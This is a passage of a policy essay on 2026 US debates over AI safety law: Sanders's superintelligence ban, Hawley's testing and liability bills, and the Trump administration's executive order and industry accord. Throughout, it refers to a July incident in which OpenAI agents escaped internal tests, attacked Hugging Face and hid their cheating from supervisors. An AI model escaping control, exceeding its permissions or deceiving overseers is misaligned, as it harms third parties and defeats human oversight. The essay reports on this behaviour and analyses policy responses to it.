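| Training computation covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations or more |
| Before development | No permission needed | Pause at first, then a charter and an advance plan |
| Before release | Published report | Federal approval |
| Superintelligence | No ban | Permanent ban |
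| Longest prison term | 10 years, for willfully defying an emergency order | 20 years |

Larkspur, the invented company with a model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ operations, would start in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier and have to do little more than file reports with the government. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, its model's training compute would be thirty times the threshold, and the company would have to stop work on the day the law took effect, without knowing when it could resume.

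Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill anyway. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) named two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, thought the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their endorsements show that some people who work on these systems would accept a law that stopped their employers' main business, though a few signatures are not evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

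Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also worries about superintelligence, credited the sponsors with taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### The December speech

The bill has not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. On December 2, Sanders called AI "a national emergency" on the Senate floor and said Congress must act immediately. No vote followed, and his declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

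The speech gave human survival more weight than his March bill had. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reported from the prepared text that he would cite the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction, along with warnings from Amodei, Musk and Meta's Alexandr Wang. He also spoke about jobs, privacy, democracy, children's emotional well-being and the local votes in November to restrict data centers. He expected some people to call him an alarmist and conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

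Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control the Senate, and he is set to chair its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. As chair, he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but if the new bill also goes to the Commerce Committee, he will not decide whether it gets a markup. He has at least one likely ally among the new senators, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who has backed similar proposals.

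### The charge that extinction warnings are hype

Part of the left thinks Sanders has fallen for the AI industry's marketing. They argue that a company that warns its product could end the world is also advertising the product's power. In their view, the warning impresses investors and distracts from the people AI is already harming. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* described this as an ongoing dispute and placed Sanders with the "doomers".

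The argument predates Sanders's bills. In March 2023, Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and neglected exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few hands. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed the case in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of doom and utopia as forms of the same hype. Sanders's moratorium bill, by contrast, quotes the 2023 letter approvingly.

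The disagreement within the labor movement is partly about what AI is. Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*, told Understanding AI (*Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*) that many labor activists see it as the "latest iteration in automation or surveillance technology". Employers use it to replace workers where they can and to monitor the rest. People who see AI this way consider worries about a machine taking over the world a distraction. Merchant said that Sanders's remarks about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left".

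The unions want less than a ban. In a joint statement on the Economic Policy Institute's website, the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and other unions ask Congress for a law with "a core focus on workers' rights and livelihoods" that would let states go further. Union leaders have nevertheless appeared with Sanders to warn about lost jobs. Ocasio-Cortez also focuses on present harms. In *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction*, she cites immigration agents using AI to surveil Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and rising electric bills.

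Some AI safety advocates also mistrust the populist left. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI could cause human extinction, went to a joint protest in Britain in February and complained of "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political action committee led by the AI safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who won narrowly.

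Sanders's defenders have a good reply to the charge that AI warnings are marketing. Marketing explains a chief executive's warnings better than it explains those of Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares, or of employees who endorsed a bill that could dissolve their employers. The July breakout was also an event rather than a forecast, and a company gains little by advertising that its agents broke into someone else's systems and that nobody noticed for almost two weeks. A warning may also be true even if a company profits from it.

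The critics have a stronger case against Sanders's evidence on jobs. The moratorium bill cites the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, who predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Microsoft sells the AI that would do this. Sanders relies on industry forecasts about both extinction and jobs, and if they are unreliable about extinction, they are unreliable about jobs too.

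They also have a point about attention. The March bill would lift the moratorium only if conditions on wages, electricity bills and union jobs were met. The sponsors' summary of the September bill includes nothing on these subjects or on privacy. The bill would not directly help a worker whose employer tracks every keystroke. Sanders could answer that the March bill is still pending, and that approval before release, which both bills require, could serve both groups. An official who checks whether a product can resist shutdown could also check how it affects privacy, though a new department might not have time for both.

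### Would a ban work?

#### The definition

The sponsors have changed their definition once. The summary from early September covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they released it, OpenAI launched its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly equal to a human mind. The early wording might therefore have outlawed Astra. The later text requires a system to exceed humans in most domains, which is a higher bar but still vague. Whether a system meets it depends on how a regulator divides human thought into domains, and on whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

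The other part of the definition, an ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is clearer, but nobody can test it directly. A regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities, which is presumably the purpose of the precursor characteristics. But these may be too broad. The agents in the July breakout tried to hide their cheating from their human supervisors, so a strict ban on systems that can deceive people could cover models already in use. The department would need to specify how much deception, and what kind, makes a model illegal.

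The pause is easier to apply because it depends on a count of operations. Like other compute thresholds, its threshold can become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Sanders's ownership bill contains a possible remedy: it uses the same figure of 10²⁵ but directs the Treasury to adjust it every year to account for gains in efficiency.

#### Enforcement

Training a frontier model takes a large data center, which is hard to hide. The moratorium bill would require public reports on every AI data center's energy use and let the Secretary of Energy inspect sites and issue subpoenas. Inspectors with those powers would have a fair chance of detecting a forbidden training run.

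They would have a harder time destroying a finished superintelligence, because the model is a file that can be copied and they would have to find every copy. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak on this point, since a bomb needs rare material that inspectors can track. The comparison is stronger on deterrence, because a 20-year sentence might make an engineer refuse an order that they would follow if only the company faced a fine.

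The more serious difficulty may be the president's control over how long the pause lasts. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had clear rules, and the president would choose the department's head. A president who thought the danger was a hoax could end the pause within months by appointing someone to write weak rules quickly, while one who wanted to stop AI altogether could make it last for years by leaving posts empty. The ownership bill protects its commissioners from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to choose and dismiss them, but a president can normally dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. The pause would therefore give the president a great deal of power over AI, which is awkward for a movement whose main complaint is that too few people hold too much of that power.

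#### Moving abroad

A company that cannot train a model in Texas may try to train it elsewhere. This is a real option, since OpenAI announced in 2025 that it was building a large data center in the United Arab Emirates. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

Under the bill, the new department would seek that agreement by working with the State Department on a worldwide ban, which the sponsors would support with export controls. These controls might be as strict as those in the moratorium bill, which would prohibit the export of AI chips and computers for data centers or large-scale training to any country without comparable laws. Since those laws must include protections for workers and the environment as well as approval before release, few if any countries would qualify at first, and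 close allies would lose access along with rivals.

Controls like these would make moving abroad expensive, because so much of the industry depends on American chips. They would have less effect on hardware already abroad, and they would give other countries a strong reason to develop their own chips. A domestic ban could therefore delay superintelligence, but a lasting ban would need the agreement of other governments. Sanders has urged Trump to seek an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping. The week Sanders introduced his bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

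## Hawley, Bannon and the populist right

Some of the people who most want to restrain AI companies support Trump on nearly everything else. They believe these companies threaten children, family, faith, paid work and the right of communities to govern themselves. They also distrust the usual remedy, a federal agency staffed by experts, because they see distant officials as another elite.

In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Senator Josh Hawley (2026) describes a dispute over a data center in his own state. Early in 2026, hundreds of people in Festus, Missouri, a city of about 14,000, filled a high school gymnasium to ask how a planned $6 billion data center would affect their electricity bills, water and land values. The council approved the project anyway, and a few weeks later voters removed every council member up for reelection. Hawley concludes that the country cannot leave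 such choices to investors and engineers in Palo Alto. He adds that "a country governed by experts is not a republic", an objection that applies to regulators as much as to companies.

### Work, faith and children

Hawley values jobs for the independence they give people as well as the income. In *We Must Bend AI to Serve the Good*, an interview with the magazine Compact, he said that people need personal independence to be free citizens of a republic, and need work to be independent. He therefore rejects a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that some in Silicon Valley propose as an answer to mass unemployment, arguing that paying a man to do nothing only deepens his problem. In June he told the Teamsters, a union best known for representing truck drivers, that "mega corporations" had "lost their moral compass", according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders,"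 backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

The religious argument is against transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Hawley attacked it in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. In extracts published in *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025), he said that people are creatures and not gods, that their limits make them humble and compassionate, and that because there is only one God, no class of men may rule over the rest. On this view, a company that tries to build a superhuman mind is doing something wrong even if the machine works perfectly. The conference's organizer, Rachel Bovard, said in her opening speech that there is "no such thing as a transhuman conservatism" (quoted in WORLD's *The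 right's looming war over AI*).

Hawley says harm to children is the concern that families in Missouri raise most urgently. In 2025 he invited the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had taken his own life, to testify before his subcommittee. They are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged their son from telling them he was struggling and coached him toward suicide. Hawley also cites a leaked Meta document that permitted chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors, which is strong evidence because it records the company's own rules. His evidence on jobs is weaker because, like Sanders, he relies on industry forecasts, such as one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years.

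### How far each of them fears catastrophe

Hawley criticized technology companies long before he turned his attention to AI. He had accused social media companies of censoring conservatives and fought a company that runs a network of traffic cameras. When Compact asked him in February 2026 about the greatest risks of AI, he said his audience knew much more than he did about the technical and national security risks, and put the replacement of workers first. As late as June he wrote that the most dangerous frontier of AI was "your child's bedroom".

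The July breakout led Hawley to make loss of control, which his 2025 testing bill had already covered, much more central to his public case. He opened an investigation into OpenAI, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and on September 30 he chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents.

Steve Bannon accepts more of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split in Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement between nationalists such as Bannon and technology magnates such as Musk. The two groups had already fought over visas for foreign technology workers when Congress considered a ten-year halt to state AI laws in 2025. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," Bannon told The Wall Street Journal. That October he signed a public statement,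 organized by the Future of Life Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In September 2026 he and Sanders appeared at the same conference in Washington. Both men thought the government was moving too slowly, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026).

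Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*, makes the religious case for this position. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book, *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Allen told Woolf that building something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", is among the most blasphemous things a person could attempt, and that even an atheist should find it disturbing.

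Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, voted for the 2025 budget bill and learned afterward that it contained the halt to state AI laws. She called the provision "a violation of state rights" and said she would have voted no if she had known about it. She also warned that nobody could know what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her objection is more modest than Bannon's because it rests only on the view that states should be free to respond if something goes wrong, whether or not superintelligence is near.

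Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also began by defending the powers of the states. In November 2025 he called federal preemption of state AI laws a subsidy to Big Tech, and in December he proposed an "AI bill of rights" for Florida. It would give parents more control over their children's use of chatbots and let local governments refuse large data centers. These measures address harms that a state can police, but even a strict Florida law could do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

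Religious conservatives disagree among themselves. In May 2025 a group of Christian ministers wrote to the White House that they wanted AI to accelerate responsibly, not slow down. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a conservative campaign strategist, told Woolf that many evangelicals have a deeper objection, believing that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. By September 2026 the Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and family life, had signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". The letter asked for mandatory government standards, with states free to add their own.

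### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley's main proposal for addressing catastrophic risk is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which he and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29, 2025. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever the developer's revenue. It defines "developer" to include anyone who owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, so a company that heavily altered someone else's open model could also fall under it.

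The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would test models, partly in secret, and try to break their safeguards at least as hard as a sophisticated attacker would. It would give each developer a formal report on the risks it found. It would also use the tests to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, deception of its operators, threats to critical infrastructure and use as a weapon by a foreign adversary. The term also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes nothing comparable to that last item.

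Developers would have to take part and give the Secretary whatever the program needed, which could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could release or sell a covered system, or give outsiders access to it, without doing both. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. For Larkspur, the invented company that started with $20 million in revenue, fines for 20 days of violations would at least equal that revenue. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, sets $1 million a day as the maximum for most violations.

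Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", as quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The text does not quite support this, because it sets no passing score and gives the Secretary no express power to reject a model. A developer that took part fully and handed over everything could release a model that the testers considered dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop that release, but S. 2938 has no equivalent. Ball's worry is more plausible as a point about delay. The bill does not define "participate", so the Energy Department could hold up a release for months by repeatedly asking for more material.

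#### Nationalization

The most controversial passage concerns superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed humans across most domains and potentially alter itself to escape human control. If superintelligence seems likely to arise, the program must develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill asks officials only to propose options and does not authorize a takeover, so Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* was wrong to say that the department would be allowed to nationalize the technology. The mention of nationalization is still striking in a bill from Hawley, who objected to Sanders's plan for public ownership of half of each large AI company.

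Other clauses keep Congress in charge, which suits Hawley's suspicion of experts. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would cover licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware, and might include a proposal for a new agency. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by law. That requirement guards against an agency expanding its own powers, but it would also make an outdated compute threshold slow to fix.

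#### The letter of September 2026

The Senate sent S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, prefers light regulation. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote. They argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage they could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Blumenthal again urged support for the bill at Hawley's hearing two weeks later.

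The July breakout is good evidence for outside testing, but it also shows a gap in the bill. OpenAI's agents escaped during the company's own tests, and under S. 2938 a system is deployed only when people outside the company get access to it. A developer's duty to participate begins earlier, when it takes steps to start training, so government testers might have found the problem first. But the bill would not have required OpenAI to wait for them before running the agents internally.

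### Chatbots, power bills and lawsuits

The GUARD Act has come closer to passing. It would ban companies from offering AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) to anyone under 18. A company could also face criminal penalties if its chatbot made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 in April 2026. In June Hawley complained that pressure against a vote in the full Senate showed which technology companies "hold power anyway". The unanimous committee vote suggests that Republicans who resist regulation of frontier models will accept rules about children, perhaps because the harm is easier to picture and the bill does not limit how capable a model may become.

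Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act in February 2026 to stop data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. The bill would require data centers to supply their own power and disclose their current and expected use of utilities. Hawley told Compact that the idea was to make them "pay their own freight". The bill would not limit construction by companies that could afford their own power plants.

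In the autumn Hawley turned to liability. At the September hearing he called AI agents "a product," according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He argued that if a recklessly made agent shut down a bank or a hospital emergency room, the people who made it should be responsible. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill to make developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would hold developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

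Lawsuits appeal to populists who distrust both companies and agencies, because a victim can bring one without waiting for an official to act. But they usually come after the damage. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor who testified at the hearing, also pointed out that criminal hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. He recommended strict liability, which is much tougher on the industry than Hawley's recklessness standard because it makes developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

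#### The call for a moratorium

In November, after heavy Republican losses in the midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to act on AI before they lost their majority in January. Among other things, he called for a national moratorium on data centers. The moratorium went well beyond the GRID Act, which would let construction continue as long as developers paid for the power.

Newsweek looked for possible allies and found few senators besides Sanders who had gone as far. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, has supported local moratoriums, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, has supported a statewide one. Blumenthal had not publicly called for a full halt. The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that Hawley had identified a real problem, because AI companies should not pass their infrastructure costs on to ordinary households. But he called a nationwide halt "a blunt and economically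 costly response". Hasan would rather make developers pay the extra costs of generating and transmitting power, which is close to what Hawley had proposed in February.

### The libertarian objections

Libertarians share the populists' dislike of distant officials and conclude that Hawley's bills would create more of them. Their best argument is about privacy. Reason explained that the GUARD Act, which aims to keep minors away from AI companions, would make chatbot companies freeze every existing account until the user proved their age, for example with a government ID or biometric data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that this could link every chatbot conversation to a verified identity. Identity data can also leak. AU10TIX, which verifies identities for TikTok, Uber and X, left personal information exposed for more than a year.

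Hawley replies that society already checks ages. "We don't let kids drive or drink," he said in his 2025 speech, and he told Compact that no amount of profit justifies destroying young people's lives. This is a strong answer to companies worried about revenue, but it does little to address the concerns of an adult who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness without showing a passport. Age checks would also leave more personal data with companies that Hawley says nobody should trust.

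The other main objection is that his bills would deter innovation. Reason argues that time spent on compliance would weaken American leadership in AI, and that fewer people will try to advance the technology if the government might take over a company whose product is too good. It also cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has sped up the search for new drugs. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, said that strict liability would have discouraged the experiments that produced the system. Barkley was criticizing the AI LEAD Act, a product liability bill that Hawley sponsors with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. The example is weaker against S. 2938, because AlphaFold used far less computation than that bill's threshold.

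Reason also compares AI developers to gun makers, whom Hawley would presumably not hold responsible for murders. The comparison is reasonable when a criminal uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email. It does not fit the July breakout, because the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, so no user was in the position of the gun owner.

A disagreement about progress underlies these disputes. The pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please! derided Hawley's 2025 speech for treating AI as mostly a transhumanist plot against working men and women. Hawley says he is neither for nor against AI, and welcomes its use against cancer and other serious diseases. He judges a technology by whether it helps a working person support a family. A libertarian would let customers and investors decide which inventions succeed. Hawley thinks this leaves out people who never chose the technology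 but live beside the data center or lose their jobs to it.

### What it costs to oppose Trump

Most of these figures have less to fear from Trump than an ordinary Republican legislator does. Bannon holds no office. DeSantis cannot run for a third consecutive term and leaves office in January 2027. Hawley won reelection in 2024 and does not face voters again until 2030. House Republicans are in a weaker position because they must win a primary every two years, especially after technology companies and investors pledged $200 million in August 2025 to two political groups that planned to target AI skeptics.

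Trump withdrew his endorsement of Greene in November 2025 and called her a traitor, and she left Congress in January 2026. AI was only one of their disagreements, and the fight over releasing the Jeffrey Epstein files mattered more, so her departure is weak evidence of what would happen to a politician who broke with him over AI alone.

Hawley has been careful to attack the companies rather than the president. In February he praised Trump for asking them to protect households from higher electricity rates. Even so, at his September hearing the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stayed close to Trump's position and stressed competition with China, while Democrats pressed for mandatory standards. Praise from Democrats may help Hawley write a bill in the next Congress, but it could hurt him in a Republican presidential primary.

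The Republican strategist Jason Roe told Raw Story that politicians who seize on AI will probably reach voters beyond their own party (*MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession*, 2026). Some progressives fear that Republicans will win over Democratic voters this way. Lindsay Owens, who runs the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, testified in August at Hawley's hearing on companies that use AI and personal data to charge each customer a different price. She told Kuttner (2026), in *The Post-Trump Republican to Watch (and Watch Out For)*, that she came away worried that Democrats "may be outflanked".

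So far Hawley's legislation has suffered most, since Trump and the Republican leaders who agree with him can block it. They are more accommodating on electricity prices, where the president and the populists want similar things. Trump said he would have signed a bill by the Ohio Republican Jon Husted to make technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers need, but Senate Democrats blocked it.

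## The Trump administration's case against safety legislation

Sanders, Hawley and Bannon think Congress is doing too little about a real danger, while President Trump thinks the danger is mostly imaginary. On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" as a hoax in six posts. His advisers and allies also argue that safety is the companies' job, that rules would drive away investment, and that a capable president can deal with whatever goes wrong. Some of these arguments would hold even if the danger were real. Meanwhile, the administration has set up a review process for new models and negotiated safety promises with six companies.

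### "Hoax" and "panic"

Trump called the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the investigation into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia or "the Global Warming Scam", RTL Today reported. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), he has called many other things a "hoax", including the Epstein files and complaints about the cost of living. The posts gave no technical reason why an AI system could not escape human control.

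David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar", now advises Trump from outside the government as co-chair of the president's technology advisory board. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He blames advocacy campaigns and media coverage for the widespread belief in the warnings. *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by 'fear-mongering playbook'* (Rozen, 2026) quotes him as saying he has seen this playbook "over and over again". He believes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials is behind the campaigns. In September, he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the elections and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

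Part of this argument is reasonable. If donors pay organizations to spread a warning, the number of people repeating it is weak evidence that it is true. A campaign can also make a remote risk feel immediate, especially in the weeks before an election. Legislators should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on the campaigners.

The July breakout is evidence of that kind. It did not show that AI agents could take over the world, and Trump's position is strongest on that point. But he also dismissed "all other things bad", which would include what happened to Hugging Face two months earlier.

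Sacks's point about money applies to both sides, since the industry has pledged large sums to political groups of its own. Trump's comparison with global warming does not help his case, because the scientific evidence for warming is very strong.

### Leaving safety to the companies

Sacks's other main argument is that if Anthropic and OpenAI think their models are unsafe, they should fix them or slow down. This argument doesn't depend on the danger being a hoax. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summed it up as "You Don't Need Washington's Permission to Slow Down".

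Sacks particularly disliked Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver, which would let rival companies discuss a slowdown without risking a breach of competition law. He told Bloomberg that making a product safe is a basic duty and that companies should not ask for legal exemptions in return. The request felt like haggling to him, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview.

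This is a fair challenge to a company that keeps building a product it says might end the world. But a company can only slow itself down. If Anthropic spent an extra year on safety and its competitors did not, the most capable models would come from companies that had taken less care, and the public might be no safer. Amodei asked for the waiver because of this problem, and Sacks's answer mostly leaves it unsolved.

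Sacks would use product liability, rather than government approval of models, to keep companies careful. He agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that a company releasing unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe is also turning to liability, with strict rules that start on December 9.

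Liability is attractive because officials do not have to work out in advance how to make a model safe. The company decides, and pays if it gets this wrong. Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it has, and potential damage beyond that amount gives it no extra reason to be careful. Amodei thinks a swarm of agents that took over the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is also unclear how much liability already exists. Sacks says developers would be liable without new regulation, whereas Hawley and Murphy wrote their bill on hacking by AI agents because they thought the law needed strengthening.

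Sacks does accept some rules. In the Bloomberg interview he backed transparency and audit standards, provided the auditors have no ties to any AI company. Two days later he told a Politico event that new regulation was not needed, so he may have meant voluntary standards. If he meant legal ones, he was closer to the FRONTIER Act than his language about panic suggests, since audits and published reports make up much of that bill.

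Speaker Johnson, who can keep a bill off the House floor, largely agrees with Sacks. Johnson and Vice President JD Vance both supported Trump after the September posts, according to *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026).

### Growth and investment

Trump called AI and data centers "the Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". On this view, regulation does immediate and fairly certain harm, because companies will build less or build elsewhere, while its benefits depend on a disaster that may never come. Sacks wrote in May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Many investors agree. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* described venture capitalists and founders at San Francisco's Tech Week as "ebullient" about the White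 House's approach.

Share prices give the argument some support. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 as investors considered how a slower AI buildout would affect demand for chips and construction materials, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A general slowdown would evidently cost shareholders money. But the July text of the FRONTIER Act would not impose one in normal times, and its most expensive duties fall on a handful of very large developers. The growth argument is much stronger against a national data center moratorium, which Sanders and Hawley both want.

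Trump's own example concerned construction permits rather than the testing of models. He complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four Finnish data center sites, but Stan noted that Trump cited no statement from the company about permits.

Supporters of regulation also argue on economic grounds that people will not use or invest in a technology they fear. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown and took a friendly call from Trump on stage on the day of the posts. Two weeks later he sat beside the president at the White House and said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

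Trump also argues that slowing AI development would let China take the lead. This argument has persuaded many people who disagree with him about how dangerous AI is.

### The president as the guardrail

In one post, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Despite the boast, there is a serious case for relying on the executive branch. Congress can take years to pass a law and years more to correct it. A president can act within days and has classified intelligence that legislators mostly lack. He can also treat companies differently when the facts call for it.

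Trump also said, as evidence, that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He did not give examples, but the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. These actions show that a president can restrain an AI company without a new law. They are also hard to reconcile with his other posts, because a government has little reason to ban a harmless model. The most charitable reading is that Trump thinks AI companies can do harm but AI itself will not take over.

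A guardrail of this kind depends on what the president knows and believes. A president who relies on voluntary reports would hear about an incident like the July breakout even later than the company did, or never. A president who thinks the warnings are a hoax may wait too long to act on one. The arrangement also lasts only while that president is in office, and a successor could be more careless than Trump or much more hostile to the industry.

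### The June executive order

On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. His own order came more than sixteen months later. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing in late May 2026 and then called it off. Sacks had intervened, which surprised White House staff who thought he supported the order. According to fn-post's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a blog and so a weak source, he warned Trump that voluntary review could "harden into de facto licensing" and that a future administration could use it against companies.

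Trump signed a very similar text on June 2, without a public ceremony. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Jones Walker, a law firm, thought officials had "papered over" their disagreement.

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a process with three steps:

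1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as utilities can use the model early to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

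Every step is voluntary, and the order expressly bars using this section to require a license or approval before release. Larkspur, the invented company from the FRONTIER Act example, could skip the process and release its model immediately without violating the order.

The order is also narrower than the safety bills. Because its tests measure only hacking ability, it would not cover a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at breaking into computers. A threshold based on ability could, however, catch a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. The NSA's threshold is secret, so only the government and the companies it tells can judge whether it is sensible.

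Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that some smaller companies and some developers of models that anyone can download did not know whether they could submit their models. They feared that customers would prefer products that seemed to have the government's approval. The framework reportedly keeps submitted models in high-security environments and limits employees' access to them during the review. If that limit covers the developer's own staff, a company that volunteers accepts a restriction on internal use that the July FRONTIER Act would impose only in an emergency.

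### The Accord and its deadlines

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts. Trump called it "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and described it as "a form of protection", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague 'Morally Binding' AI Deal* (2026).

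Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* sets out the four layers of control that the companies promised:

- Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and aim to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team with real authority would check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
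- An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure that the company acts on them.

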